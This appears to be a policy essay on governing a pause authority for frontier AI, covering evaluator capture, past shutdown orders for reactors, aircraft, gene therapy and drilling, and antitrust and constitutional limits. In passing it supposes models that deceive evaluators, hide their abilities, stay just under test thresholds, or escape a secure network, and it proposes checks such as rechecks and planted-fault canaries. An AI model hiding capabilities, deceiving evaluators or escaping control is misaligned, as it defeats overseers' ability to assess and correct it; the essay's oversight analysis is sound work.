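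The factory audits didn't work. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors can't have taken all the measurements. In the factories that kept the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low readings.

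The trial covered 473 factories and randomly put about half under a new system with four parts:

- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit;
- independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

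Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties, cut the most. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

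The trial tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. A factory can add a bribe to the auditor's fixed fee if nobody repeats the readings. If factories still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with some checks.

The package would be harder to use for AI. A second engineer could sample the same chimney and know what to measure, whereas evaluators still disagree about how to measure a model's tendency to deceive. Rechecking 20% of results is also a weaker deterrent when there are so few developers to audit. An auditor who falsified ten Gujarat readings had an 89% chance that at least one would be rechecked, while an AI auditor who slants the one report that matters has an 80% chance of avoiding a recheck. A pause authority should therefore repeat every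 test that could decide a case, which is feasible with so few developers. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with roughly five frontier labs, a government could even run the assessments itself, faster and more independently than a new market of private assessors.

### Boeing's engineers and the banks' examiners

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work. It used to appoint these engineers itself, and they reported to it. Under a system that Boeing adopted in 2009, the company chose them and they reported to its managers. About 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

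The House transportation committee's 2020 report found that 39% of the engineers who responded to a Boeing survey had felt undue pressure. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the flight-control software involved in the two crashes that led regulators to ground the 737 MAX. Congress has since required the FAA to approve each engineer individually and banned companies from interfering with their work.

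The FAA case is a warning against letting a developer pick the people who certify its models, but nobody knows how many faults the FAA would have missed if it had done all the work itself. Flying had also become much safer over the decades in which the FAA delegated work. The figures also show that an overseer can have full legal authority and still know only what the company tells it.

Embedded bank examiners are a closer parallel to the evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf points out that the government requires the examiners to be there, and argues that this kind of monitoring fails without legal force. He is probably right, but legal force alone isn't enough. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why it had missed the problems that led to the financial crisis. Its staff described a culture of deference to banks, and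 one recalled seeing capture "set in" within three weeks. Carmen Segarra, an examiner placed at Goldman Sachs, said the New York Fed fired her in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding. The Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit.

Better statistical evidence comes from state-chartered banks, which federal and state examiners must by law take turns inspecting. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found that federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. They found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. The leniency was related to concern for the local economy and, to some extent, a lack of resources. An American agency worried about losing to China might similarly go easy on American developers, even if none of its staff wanted to work for one.

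### Matching remedies to channels

| Remedy | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Paying a lenient evaluator more, or dropping a strict one | Developers can lobby together to shrink the pool, or give free computing power outside it |
| Random assignment | Shopping for an easy evaluator | Every evaluator on the list may be lenient or share one outlook |
| Repeat checks | Shading a result without risk | A model can fool both teams, and both may make the same mistake |
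| Cooling-off period | A job offer as an immediate reward | Jobs after the period ends, and friendships |
| Published reasons | Quiet favours and political orders | Secret evidence, or a respectable reason that hides the real one |

Pooled funding needs protection from whoever controls it. If Congress sets the body's budget every year, the government can punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting that budget. A levy on developers, fixed for several years, would be safer and would also stop them from withholding money during a dispute. The levy should cover computing power as well as salaries, because an evaluator can refuse a developer's money and still need its models, as METR's example shows.

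Cooling-off periods look weaker, because the state bank examiners were lenient without any apparent prospect of reward, and many of the SEC's lawyers were tough even though they later changed sides. A cooling-off period of a year or two would still prevent the worst cases, such as an evaluator negotiating a job while writing a report.

No remedy in the table does much about a shared outlook. The authority could ask members to publish, before they hear a case, how much harm they think a false alarm and a missed danger would each do. Readers could then see whether a pause followed from the evidence or from the members' fears, and a government could notice if all five seats had gone to people who gave nearly the same answer. People from outside the evaluation business should also help write the rules on evaluators' independence. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) notes that METR staff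 contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence and access of outside evaluators. Their experience is useful, but they are also helping to set a standard for organisations like their own.

### Detecting capture early

The false readings just below the limit in Gujarat suggest an inexpensive way to check auditors' results. In the earlier example, a model fails if it breaks into three of ten networks. If auditors report a dozen models that broke into two and only one that broke into three, somebody should repeat the tests. If the models then break into three or four, the auditors understated their results. If they break into two again, the developers may instead be training their models to stay just under the threshold.

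Random assignment also makes it possible to compare auditors, because developers of the safest models can't choose a particular auditor. But there will be few cases to compare. With the earlier error rates, about 14% of models fail a test. An honest auditor who tests 20 models would still have a 5% chance of failing none, and among five such auditors there is a 22% chance that at least one would fail none. A record with no failures is therefore a reason to repeat some of the auditor's tests, but not enough to accuse the auditor.

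The authority could check for political bias by giving a second panel the same evidence with the company's name removed. If the panel that knows the name is consistently harsher on one developer than the second panel is, that suggests bias. Specialists will sometimes recognise the model anyway, so this would work better for incident records than for detailed accounts of training. The authority should also log every contact with ministers, lobbyists and campaign groups about an open case, and publish the log once the case has closed.

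Capture is hardest to detect when a body never pauses its funders, because a long record without pauses could also mean that nothing dangerous has happened. An outside reviewer could test for capture by occasionally submitting a model with a planted fault as though it were an ordinary case. The developer would have to cooperate, but the body's evaluators and members wouldn't know. If they cleared the model, the reviewer could read their notes to see whether they had missed the fault or had found it and talked themselves out of acting.

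## What past industry-wide shutdown orders show

Regulators have stopped whole groups of companies before, including companies that had done nothing wrong. Five orders, covering reactors, aircraft, medical trials and oil wells, show how much officials knew when they acted, how long the stops lasted and how the orders held up in court. These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, so they can't show how often such orders succeed.

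### Five reactors with the same error

In March 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut down five reactors in the eastern United States because one engineering firm, Stone & Webster, had designed pipes for all of them with the same faulty computer program. The program estimated the load an earthquake would put on each pipe. Earthquakes shake a pipe in several directions at once, and the program let a load in one direction cancel a load in another.

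Suppose horizontal shaking puts a load of +3 on a pipe support and vertical shaking puts a load of −2 on it. The program would add them and get 1. But the two loads might push the same way at some moment, and a support built for a load of 1 could then break. Engineers should instead either add the loads' sizes, which gives 5, or take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 3.6.

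The error was discovered by accident. Moseley (1979), in *Information Notice No. 79-06, Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping*, explains that engineers at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania recalculated some stresses partly because a manufacturer's drawings gave the wrong weight for its valves. The owner reported in October 1978 that some stresses were too high, but NRC staff didn't learn the cause until 8 March 1979. They then asked Stone & Webster whether it had used the same version of the program for the Surry plant in Virginia, and it had. Beaver Valley's owner shut down its reactor the next day.

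On 13 March 1979, the NRC's director of reactor regulation gave Surry's owner 48 hours to shut down the one reactor there still running (Denton, 1979). The owner could ask for a hearing, but the order took effect without one. To restart, the owner had to recalculate the loads on every affected safety system and fix any parts that fell short. The director hadn't found a weak pipe at Surry, but he knew that several pipes at Beaver Valley exceeded the limits and that the same program had produced both designs. This makes the order the clearest precedent for stopping one AI developer on evidence about another.

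The shutdown was also expensive. Replacing the lost electricity cost about $450,000 a day for the Maine Yankee plant and $160,000 a day for Beaver Valley, according to Kenneke (1979) in *Answers to Commissioner Ahearne's Questions*. He added that neither the owners nor the NRC's staff were weighing the earthquake risk against these costs, partly because the consequences of a severe earthquake were so hard to predict.

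That calculation can be done roughly for Maine Yankee. NRC seismologists expected an earthquake as large as a plant should be able to operate through to hit each site about once every 200 to 400 years. The NRC ended the plant's shutdown order on 24 May, after 72 days (NRC 1979), so the chance of such an earthquake during the shutdown was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. Replacement power for those days cost about $32 million. Even if such an earthquake were certain to cause an accident, the shutdown was worth its cost only if the accident would have done at least $33 billion of damage. That suggests the NRC could have let the plant run while engineers checked the pipes, though few people would have argued for this after the Three Mile Island accident on 28 March.

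In April, Kenneke thought Beaver Valley might restart in mid or late May, but the NRC did not lift the order until 8 August, according to *Weekly Information Report* (Rehm, 1979). Stone & Webster had to rerun more than 200 calculations for the affected plants, and when each plant could reopen depended largely on how fast its engineers worked.

The congressional audit office, GAO, found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) shutdown decisions looked inconsistent because other plants with similar problems had kept running. It wanted the agency to give owners clearer signals of what could lead to a shutdown. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) also criticizes the NRC as inconsistent, for allowing the Diablo Canyon plant in California to operate with unresolved earthquake problems.

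### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off. A Lion Air MAX had crashed in Indonesia less than five months earlier, and the two accidents killed 346 people. China and Indonesia decided to ground the aircraft within about a day, according to Fortune's *Boeing Under Pressure as China Grounds the 737 MAX 8* (2019). EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, followed on 12 March. One reason given in its order, *Boeing 737-8 MAX and 737-9 MAX* (2019), was that "it cannot be excluded" that similar causes had contributed to both crashes.

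That evening the American regulator, the FAA, announced that its review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" (FAA, 2021). It grounded the MAX the next day, after wreckage from the second crash and better satellite data revealed similarities between the two flights. The European and American regulators mostly disagreed about the burden of proof. EASA acted because it couldn't rule out a common cause, while the FAA waited for data that pointed to one.

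Some FAA engineers had wanted to act sooner. Shepardson (2023), in *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*, reports that one of them drafted a risk analysis on 12 March, which an official interpreted as a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. If that estimate was right and the whole fleet had kept flying, the chance of a crash was about 1 in 200 per day. The engineer never finished the analysis because detailed flight data were not available. According to CNN (2023), an inspector general later concluded that the FAA had followed its usual practice of waiting for such data, but called the agency's processes "outdated".

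The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) covered every American airline that flew the 737 MAX and every MAX in American territory. Aircraft already in the air could land, and airlines could get permits to fly empty ones to a repair base. An airline that disobeyed could lose its licence to operate. Anyone with a substantial interest in the order had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

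The 737 MAX grounding lasted 20 months. When it ended, the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020) confirmed that the crashes had a common cause. Airlines had to modify each aircraft, retrain their pilots and do maintenance before flying passengers again. Other countries made their own decisions about returning the aircraft to service. Shepardson puts the cost to Boeing at more than $20 billion. Some of that compensated the airlines, which had done nothing wrong. Boeing (2020) reported a $2.6 billion charge in a single quarter for concessions to customers.

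A later grounding was much shorter. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9, and the next day the FAA grounded only the aircraft with that kind of panel. Mechanics knew what to inspect, and the first of these aircraft carried passengers again within three weeks.

### Gene therapy trials using the same technique

In a trial in Paris, doctors used a retrovirus to carry a healthy gene into the blood stem cells of children born without a working immune system. The treatment worked for most of them, but in August 2002 one child developed an illness like leukaemia. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) halted three similar American trials. Germany went further. After a meeting on 17 September, doctors there were to treat no new patients with cells modified by retroviruses until further notice, according to the German regulator, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut (2002).

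The FDA learned of a second case on 20 December, Science (2003) reported. On 14 January the agency extended its halt to all American trials that used retroviruses to put genes into blood stem cells, whatever disease they were meant to treat (announcement reproduced in Lim and Chee, 2003). The FDA knew of no similar illness among the patients in those trials.

The halt affected about 30 trials. About 30 others also used retroviruses but put the genes into other kinds of cell, and they could continue. The FDA had therefore defined a "similar" trial by the kind of virus and the kind of cell. Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme for AI lacks a definition this clear. The order was also limited. BioWorld (2003) describes it as a halt to enrolling new patients, and notes that the government's scientific advisers could only recommend such a step, while the FDA could order it.

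The agency began to ease the halt in April 2003, although nobody had made the virus safe. It considered trials case by case, giving priority to those for patients with life-threatening diseases and few other options. Researchers had to watch patients more closely and warn them about leukaemia.

Later results suggest that the alarm was justified, though the shared technique was much more dangerous for some patients than for others. Five of the 20 children in the Paris trial and a similar London trial eventually developed leukaemia, as did seven of ten patients in a German trial for a different immune disease. But for many years doctors saw no leukaemia in patients who had received similar treatment for a third immune disease.

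### Two orders that lost in court

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. On 28 May Interior Secretary Ken Salazar banned drilling new deepwater wells for six months. The ban covered water deeper than 500 feet and stopped work on 33 wells, most of which belonged to companies that had no part in the accident.

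Companies that serve the oil industry sued on 7 June, according to the law firm Jackson Walker (2016). One group of them had over 10,000 employees. On 22 June a federal judge blocked the ban. The judge, Feldman (2010), doubted in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al* that a fault on one rig made every rig dangerous. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Hornbeck Offshore Servs. v. Salazar* (2010), his main objections were that he saw no evidence that Salazar had balanced safety against the policy of developing oil leases or considered any alternative to a general ban.

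The government's safety report also wrongly implied that outside engineers had reviewed its recommendation for a six-month ban. Several of them protested that they had seen a narrower proposal and had never agreed to a blanket halt. The Interior Department's inspector general later traced the misleading passage to an edit by White House staff. The department might have lost anyway, but the passage gave the judge good reason to distrust the rest of its case.

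Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf* quotes one of the group's lawyers, who defended the ban by comparing it to grounding a fleet after a 747 crash. Judge Feldman used the same comparison against the ban, asking whether all aircraft are dangerous because one was. Neither comparison quite fits, because the FAA grounded only one design in 2019, and Airbus aircraft kept flying. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judge's Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* (2010) makes a better criticism, that Feldman said nothing about the emergency the ban was meant to address.

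Salazar issued a second ban on 12 July, this time defining it by the type of drilling equipment and explaining it more fully. He lifted it on 12 October, but operators still had to meet new safety rules and show that they could contain a blowout. The department didn't approve the first new deepwater well until the end of February 2011. Feldman held the department in contempt for issuing the second ban, as Environmental Law Reporter records, and an appeals court reversed him in 2012. A federal study in September 2010 estimated that the halt would temporarily eliminate 8,000 to 12,000 Gulf Coast jobs.

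Germany's order had the weakest connection to the event that prompted it. After an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan on 11 March 2011, Angela Merkel's government and the German states shut down the country's seven oldest reactors for three months. An eighth was already out of service. Months earlier, the government had extended the lives of all German reactors. Officials had found no new fault in the seven reactors and chose them by age. In May the national Reactor Safety Commission reported that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against floods and power cuts.

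The shutdown became permanent anyway, because in the summer parliament passed a law to phase out nuclear power. RWE, which owned the Biblis plant, had challenged the three-month order, and in 2013 a court in the state of Hesse ruled it unlawful because officials hadn't given RWE a hearing or shown the danger that the law required. Germany's highest administrative court let the ruling stand. RWE then claimed €235 million in damages. A rival, E.ON, had obeyed the order without suing, and in 2016 a court in Hanover rejected its claim for about €380 million partly for that reason. The utilities later gave up such claims in a wider deal over nuclear waste.

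The phase-out law cost the government more. The Constitutional Court upheld most of it in 2016 but required compensation for some of the electricity the companies could no longer produce and for investments they had made after the extension. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion.

### The five orders compared

| Order | Trigger | Who had to stop | Speed | Length | Known cost | Way back | Courts |
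|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors, 1979 | Error in earthquake calculations | Owners of five reactors designed with one program | 5 days after the NRC learned the cause | 10 weeks to over 5 months | $160,000 a day at Beaver Valley, $450,000 at Maine Yankee | Recalculate loads and make repairs | No known challenge |
| US gene therapy trials, 2003 | Second leukaemia case in Paris | Sponsors of about 30 trials | 25 days after news of the case | About 3 months before the FDA eased it | No estimate | Case-by-case approval and closer monitoring | No known challenge |
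| US deepwater drilling, 2010 | Deepwater Horizon explosion | Companies drilling new deepwater wells | 38 days | 4.5 months, with a gap after the ruling | 8,000 to 12,000 temporary jobs | New safety rules and a plan to contain blowouts | Judge blocked the first ban |
| German reactors, 2011 | Fukushima accident | Owners of the seven oldest reactors | About a week | 3 months, then permanent | €2.4 billion in compensation for the later law | None | Court ruled an order against RWE unlawful |
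| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Second crash | Every airline flying the MAX in the US | 3 days | 20 months | Over $20 billion for Boeing | New software, pilot training and maintenance | No known challenge |

All five orders stopped companies that hadn't had an accident, but they didn't all stop competitors of the company at fault. The MAX order stopped Boeing's customers from flying the plane and helped Boeing's main competitor, Airbus. The gene therapy halt comes closest to a coordinated pause in AI, because it stopped separate research teams that were developing their own treatments with the same technique.

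Regulators based three of the orders on a specific shared feature: a computer program, an aircraft design, or a type of virus in a type of cell. Nobody is known to have challenged those three. Salazar relied on water depth and Germany on age, which are much weaker predictors of whether a particular rig or reactor will fail. These cases don't show that courts accept specific orders and reject general ones, because Feldman objected mainly to the missing reasons, RWE won partly because it had no hearing, and no judge tested the other three. But an official who can name the shared feature will find it easier to write the reasons for an order.

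An AI pause covering all models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would resemble the drilling ban. A pause covering all models trained with a method that has taught one of them to hide its abilities would be closer to the 1979 order, and would give developer B something it can check.

### Where AI differs

Fewer than 400 Boeing 737 MAX aircraft were in service when regulators grounded them in 2019, and a grounded aircraft can't carry passengers anywhere else. But a body that paused AI developers couldn't recall copies of a model that had already spread.

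An AI developer's compliance is also much harder to check. Anyone at an airport could have noticed a MAX taking off, and a reactor that keeps running sends electricity to the grid. A data centre may use about as much power when it serves customers as when it trains a model. An AI order would need the kind of verified records of computing use that the AI Futures Project wants, in place before the emergency.

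Foreign regulators helped ground the Boeing 737 MAX because their own citizens were flying on it. China grounded it before the United States did and lost no advantage by doing so. An American AI pause would instead give developer D in China time to catch up. The drilling ban had a small version of this problem because rigs can be moved abroad. Diamond Offshore sent two from the Gulf to Egypt and the Republic of Congo.

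An AI pause may differ most from these shutdowns in how it ends. The NRC could tell owners which loads to recalculate, and the FAA had certification standards for the revised MAX. Nobody has an equivalent test that shows a powerful AI model is safe. But standards can develop quickly. According to the NRC, the government had no specific guidance on combining earthquake loads when it first reviewed the five American reactors, and design firms used different methods. By 1979 the industry had a common practice.

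The FDA's experience is more encouraging for AI than the two nuclear cases or the Boeing 737 MAX grounding. The FDA let trials restart even though no safe virus was available, by limiting who could receive the treatment and watching those patients closely. An AI authority could similarly let a developer resume work on a model with dangerous hacking skills, but only inside a secure network and with an outside evaluator present. This wouldn't work if the model might escape from that network. Trial patients also consent to the risk, which most people an escaped model could harm would not have done.

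### Lessons that still apply

A pause authority should look for suppliers that developers have in common. The NRC asked the engineering firm that had designed both plants and learned that Surry probably had the same fault. Frontier developers also share contractors, such as firms that sell training data or set up tests. If one developer's model learned a dangerous skill from a purchased data set, the seller could tell the authority within a day who else had bought it, and rival developers would not have to show one another their methods.

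The authority shouldn't wait for a second disaster before acting. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The FDA did better after the first leukaemia case. It stopped the three most similar trials, then widened the halt when a second child fell ill. Unless a missed danger could be catastrophic, an AI authority could likewise start by pausing A and any other developer known to use the suspected method, then extend the pause if another developer's model failed too.

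An authority can act quickly with one order and give its full reasoning in another. Salazar took more than five weeks to issue his first ban and still didn't explain it well enough. A short emergency halt, like the 24-hour one described earlier, would give an AI authority time to hear the developers and write a longer order with full reasons and a list of the narrower measures it had rejected. If the authority cites outside experts, they should approve the final text, including who must stop and for how long.

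The 1979 orders let each plant reopen without waiting for the others, as developer B should be able to do. But the delays that year suggest that the authority should count its evaluators before it announces a date. If three developers' models need retesting and the only qualified firm can test one a month, the last developer will wait three months even if its model passes the first time. Any estimate of a pause's cost should account for that wait.

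Someone has to decide beforehand who pays for a mistaken or unlawful order. The German rulings gave companies a reason to sue at once, because E.ON lost its claim partly because it had complied without challenging the order. Airlines could recover some of their losses from Boeing, but if one developer's model reveals a fault in a common training method, the other developers have no supplier to bill. Making the first developer compensate them would give it a strong reason to hide the fault. A fund that all developers pay into each year would avoid this, and it could also compensate a developer that promptly reported its own fault.

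## Legal authority and public legitimacy

Frontier developers that agree to stop together may break the law even if the danger is real. American antitrust law is based on the idea that rivals should compete, and it is especially strict about agreements to hold back products. A pause by contract is therefore the easiest kind to challenge in court, although it needs no new law to set up.

### Why an agreed pause may be illegal

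Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering the reasons for them. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that agreements to limit output are the classic example of a per se violation, and that a coordinated pause has the same form. If developers A, B and C promise one another not to train or release models for three months, a judge might treat them like three steel mills that agreed to close for the summer.

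The antitrust risk grows as developers commit more firmly to pausing. In Alaga and Schuett's voluntary version, each developer decides alone, so there is no agreement to challenge. A contract among the developers carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but Felstead points out that one developer's failed test would still reduce the others' output.

In the earlier payoff example, A and B would each sign only a contract that took effect once both had signed. That condition makes the pause worth joining, but it would also help a plaintiff prove that the two rivals had a deal with each other.

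Safety may not be a defence if developers are sued under antitrust law for agreeing to pause. In 1978 an engineers' society told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering could endanger the public. The Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Developers have a better argument than the engineers did, because a pause would follow a failed test and then end, while the bidding ban applied to every project. An escaped model would also mostly hurt people who aren't its developer's customers, so competition does little to protect them. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient for this kind of reason, but a company's lawyers would still have to weigh the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

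### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. In *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, Levine (2026) describes the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* as unusual because the plaintiffs say the companies made their deal in public. Amodei proposed a slowdown in his September essay, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed it the same day. The plaintiffs argue that subscribers will pay the same price for models that improve more slowly than they would have under competition. They don't claim that prices went up.

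Suppose 20 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and an agreed slowdown makes the service worth 5% less for six months. They lose $120 million, which the court would triple to $360 million. That is far less than the $5 billion a pause cost each developer in an earlier example, so subscribers' claims alone might not deter a company that wanted to stop. Business customers could bring much larger claims.

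The case has weaknesses. The plaintiffs concede that the alleged agreement hasn't yet affected any product, and praising a rival's essay is not the same as promising to follow it. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to companies slowing down individually. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't oppose the companies asking the government for regulation. The Supreme Court has protected such lobbying since 1961, even when rivals lobby together for a law that limits competition. A signed pause contract would give future plaintiffs a much stronger case.

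The companies' responses were due in mid-October, and the first case conference is on 23 December. By early December there were no reports of a ruling.

### Waivers and guidance

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let developers discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. AI companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a much broader antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which the administration called "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had already questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

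Official guidance looks more likely. The Justice Department and the FTC are revising their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, has asked them to include safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the contributing antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that developers already have more room to cooperate than the dispute suggests. For instance, they can ask the Justice Department to state in a letter whether it would challenge a specific plan.

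But guidance only describes what the federal agencies intend to do. It can't prevent subscribers or states from suing. State attorneys general have rejected bright-line safe harbours even for sharing information, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*.

Congress could bar private lawsuits. In March, Felstead suggested in Lawfare that it copy the antitrust exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Thomas's stopgap, a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, would give developers a defence without a new law. But the attorney general would first have to consult the FTC chair, currently Ferguson, and find that nothing less restrictive would work. The simplest answer is a law that orders developers to stop, because complying with it would not be a conspiracy.

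### Why a private body needs a government supervisor

If Congress required developers to join an industry body, it would mostly remove the antitrust risk but create a constitutional one. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set working hours for their smaller competitors. Congress may use private organisations to help regulate an industry, but a government agency has to stay in charge.

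The brokerage Alpine Securities has tested how far this rule limits FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body. In 2022, a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money and ordered it to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution and stop charging certain fees. FINRA later concluded that Alpine had violated the order more than 35,000 times and began a fast-track case to expel it, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

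In November 2024 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled that FINRA couldn't expel Alpine this way until the SEC had reviewed the decision. FINRA changed its rules to comply. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's broader challenge in June 2025, so the remaining questions went back to a trial judge, Beryl Howell. She dismissed the suit on 23 April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed*, 2026). Howell found that she had no jurisdiction over one of the eight claims, about jury trials, and ruled for FINRA on the other seven, mainly because the SEC can change FINRA's rules and review its penalties. Alpine planned to appeal, and by early December there were no reports of a decision.

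An AI standards body could therefore find that A's model had failed and recommend that A, B and C stop, but a government official should approve the order before it binds them. The official could do this overnight. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* quotes a lawyer for brokers who calls the SEC's review of FINRA's decisions "symbolic at best", because the agency relies on a record that FINRA compiled. That objection would be even stronger if an official had one night to read an AI body's evidence and no technical staff to help.

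None of this applies to a body whose only power comes from contracts, since its members have chosen to obey it. Those members face problems under antitrust law instead.

### Whether an agency can be independent of the president

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress can't stop the president from firing members of the FTC at will. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, although the law allowed removal only for cause. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that Congress had relied on when designing dozens of agencies.

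The decision formally covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) predicts that it will apply to most commissions that make rules for private companies, rule on cases against them or sue them. Ordering companies to stop training would plainly be a use of that kind of power. On the same day, the Court upheld job protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI authority would lack.

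Congress could still make a pause authority harder for a president to control. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority, so that members from the president's party couldn't act alone, but warns that this could slow an agency down or stop it from acting. This drawback is worse than it sounds for AI, because a supermajority rule helps prevent a president from using a pause to punish a company but doesn't prevent him from blocking a pause by firing members who vote for it.

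Congress might try to avoid this by putting the experts outside the executive branch. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own work, according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. Such a panel could tell Congress that a model had crossed a threshold, but it probably couldn't trigger a pause automatically. In 1986 the Court struck down part of a budget law that required the president to make spending cuts specified in a report by the comptroller general, whom only Congress could remove. The Court held that the comptroller general was carrying out the law, which is the executive's job.

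Judges are the most secure independent decision-makers because they have life tenure. A law could let an agency order a short halt but require a court's approval for a longer one, as one version of Anthropic's June framework does. But if the president tells the agency not to seek that approval, the court never hears the case. California could give a state regulator secure terms, since *Slaughter* concerns federal officials, but Congress could override a state's pause law.

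American courts might not enforce a pause order from an international authority such as the technical body MIRI has proposed. In 2006, the D.C. Circuit refused to enforce as law a decision that the parties to the Montreal Protocol had made after the United States joined. Congress would therefore need to direct an American agency to turn each pause order into a domestic one.

### Emergency powers already on the books

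The AI Futures Project has claimed that the US government could already make American developers pace their work and would need little time to set this up. One reader objected on the group's blog that no existing statute mentions frontier training runs or limits on computing power, so the government would have to stretch an emergency law.

One possible legal basis for a pause is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets presidents restrict foreign transactions. The Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act doesn't authorise tariffs. The Court counted it against the president that none of his predecessors had used the act to impose them, and no president has used it to slow a technology either. The act also requires a threat that comes largely from abroad, and a model escaping from an American developer's test network would hardly meet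 that requirement.

The Defense Production Act lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Although the act is mainly meant to increase production, officials have also used it in ways that reduced some production. During the Korean War, they rationed steel, copper and aluminium because weapons factories needed the metal, and civilian manufacturers had to produce less. A president who moved computing power from AI training to cyber defence would therefore have a much better case under the act than one who ordered the chips to sit idle.

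The reader also estimates that a new law would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule. This seems too pessimistic for an emergency, because agencies can skip public comment when they have good cause, and the June directive against Anthropic took effect the day it was issued. Another reader replied that Congress passed bills within days after the September 11 attacks and during the COVID-19 pandemic. A pause law would need more careful definitions than an emergency spending bill, which is a good reason to draft it in advance.

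Some replies went further and argued that the administration would act whether or not the law allowed it, as it had with AI companies this year. President Truman tried this in April 1952, when he seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later. A legally doubtful AI pause might last about as long. That could be enough time to contain one dangerous model, but a permanent authority would need a firmer legal basis.

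### Expert judgment and political choice

One reason to leave urgent decisions to experts is that a politician who hears on Saturday that a model has escaped can't learn to read its logs by Monday. Politicians also have an incentive to wait, because people can see the harm a pause does but not the disaster it prevented. Similarly, many countries let central banks set interest rates because a government facing an election might otherwise cut them too far and cause inflation later.

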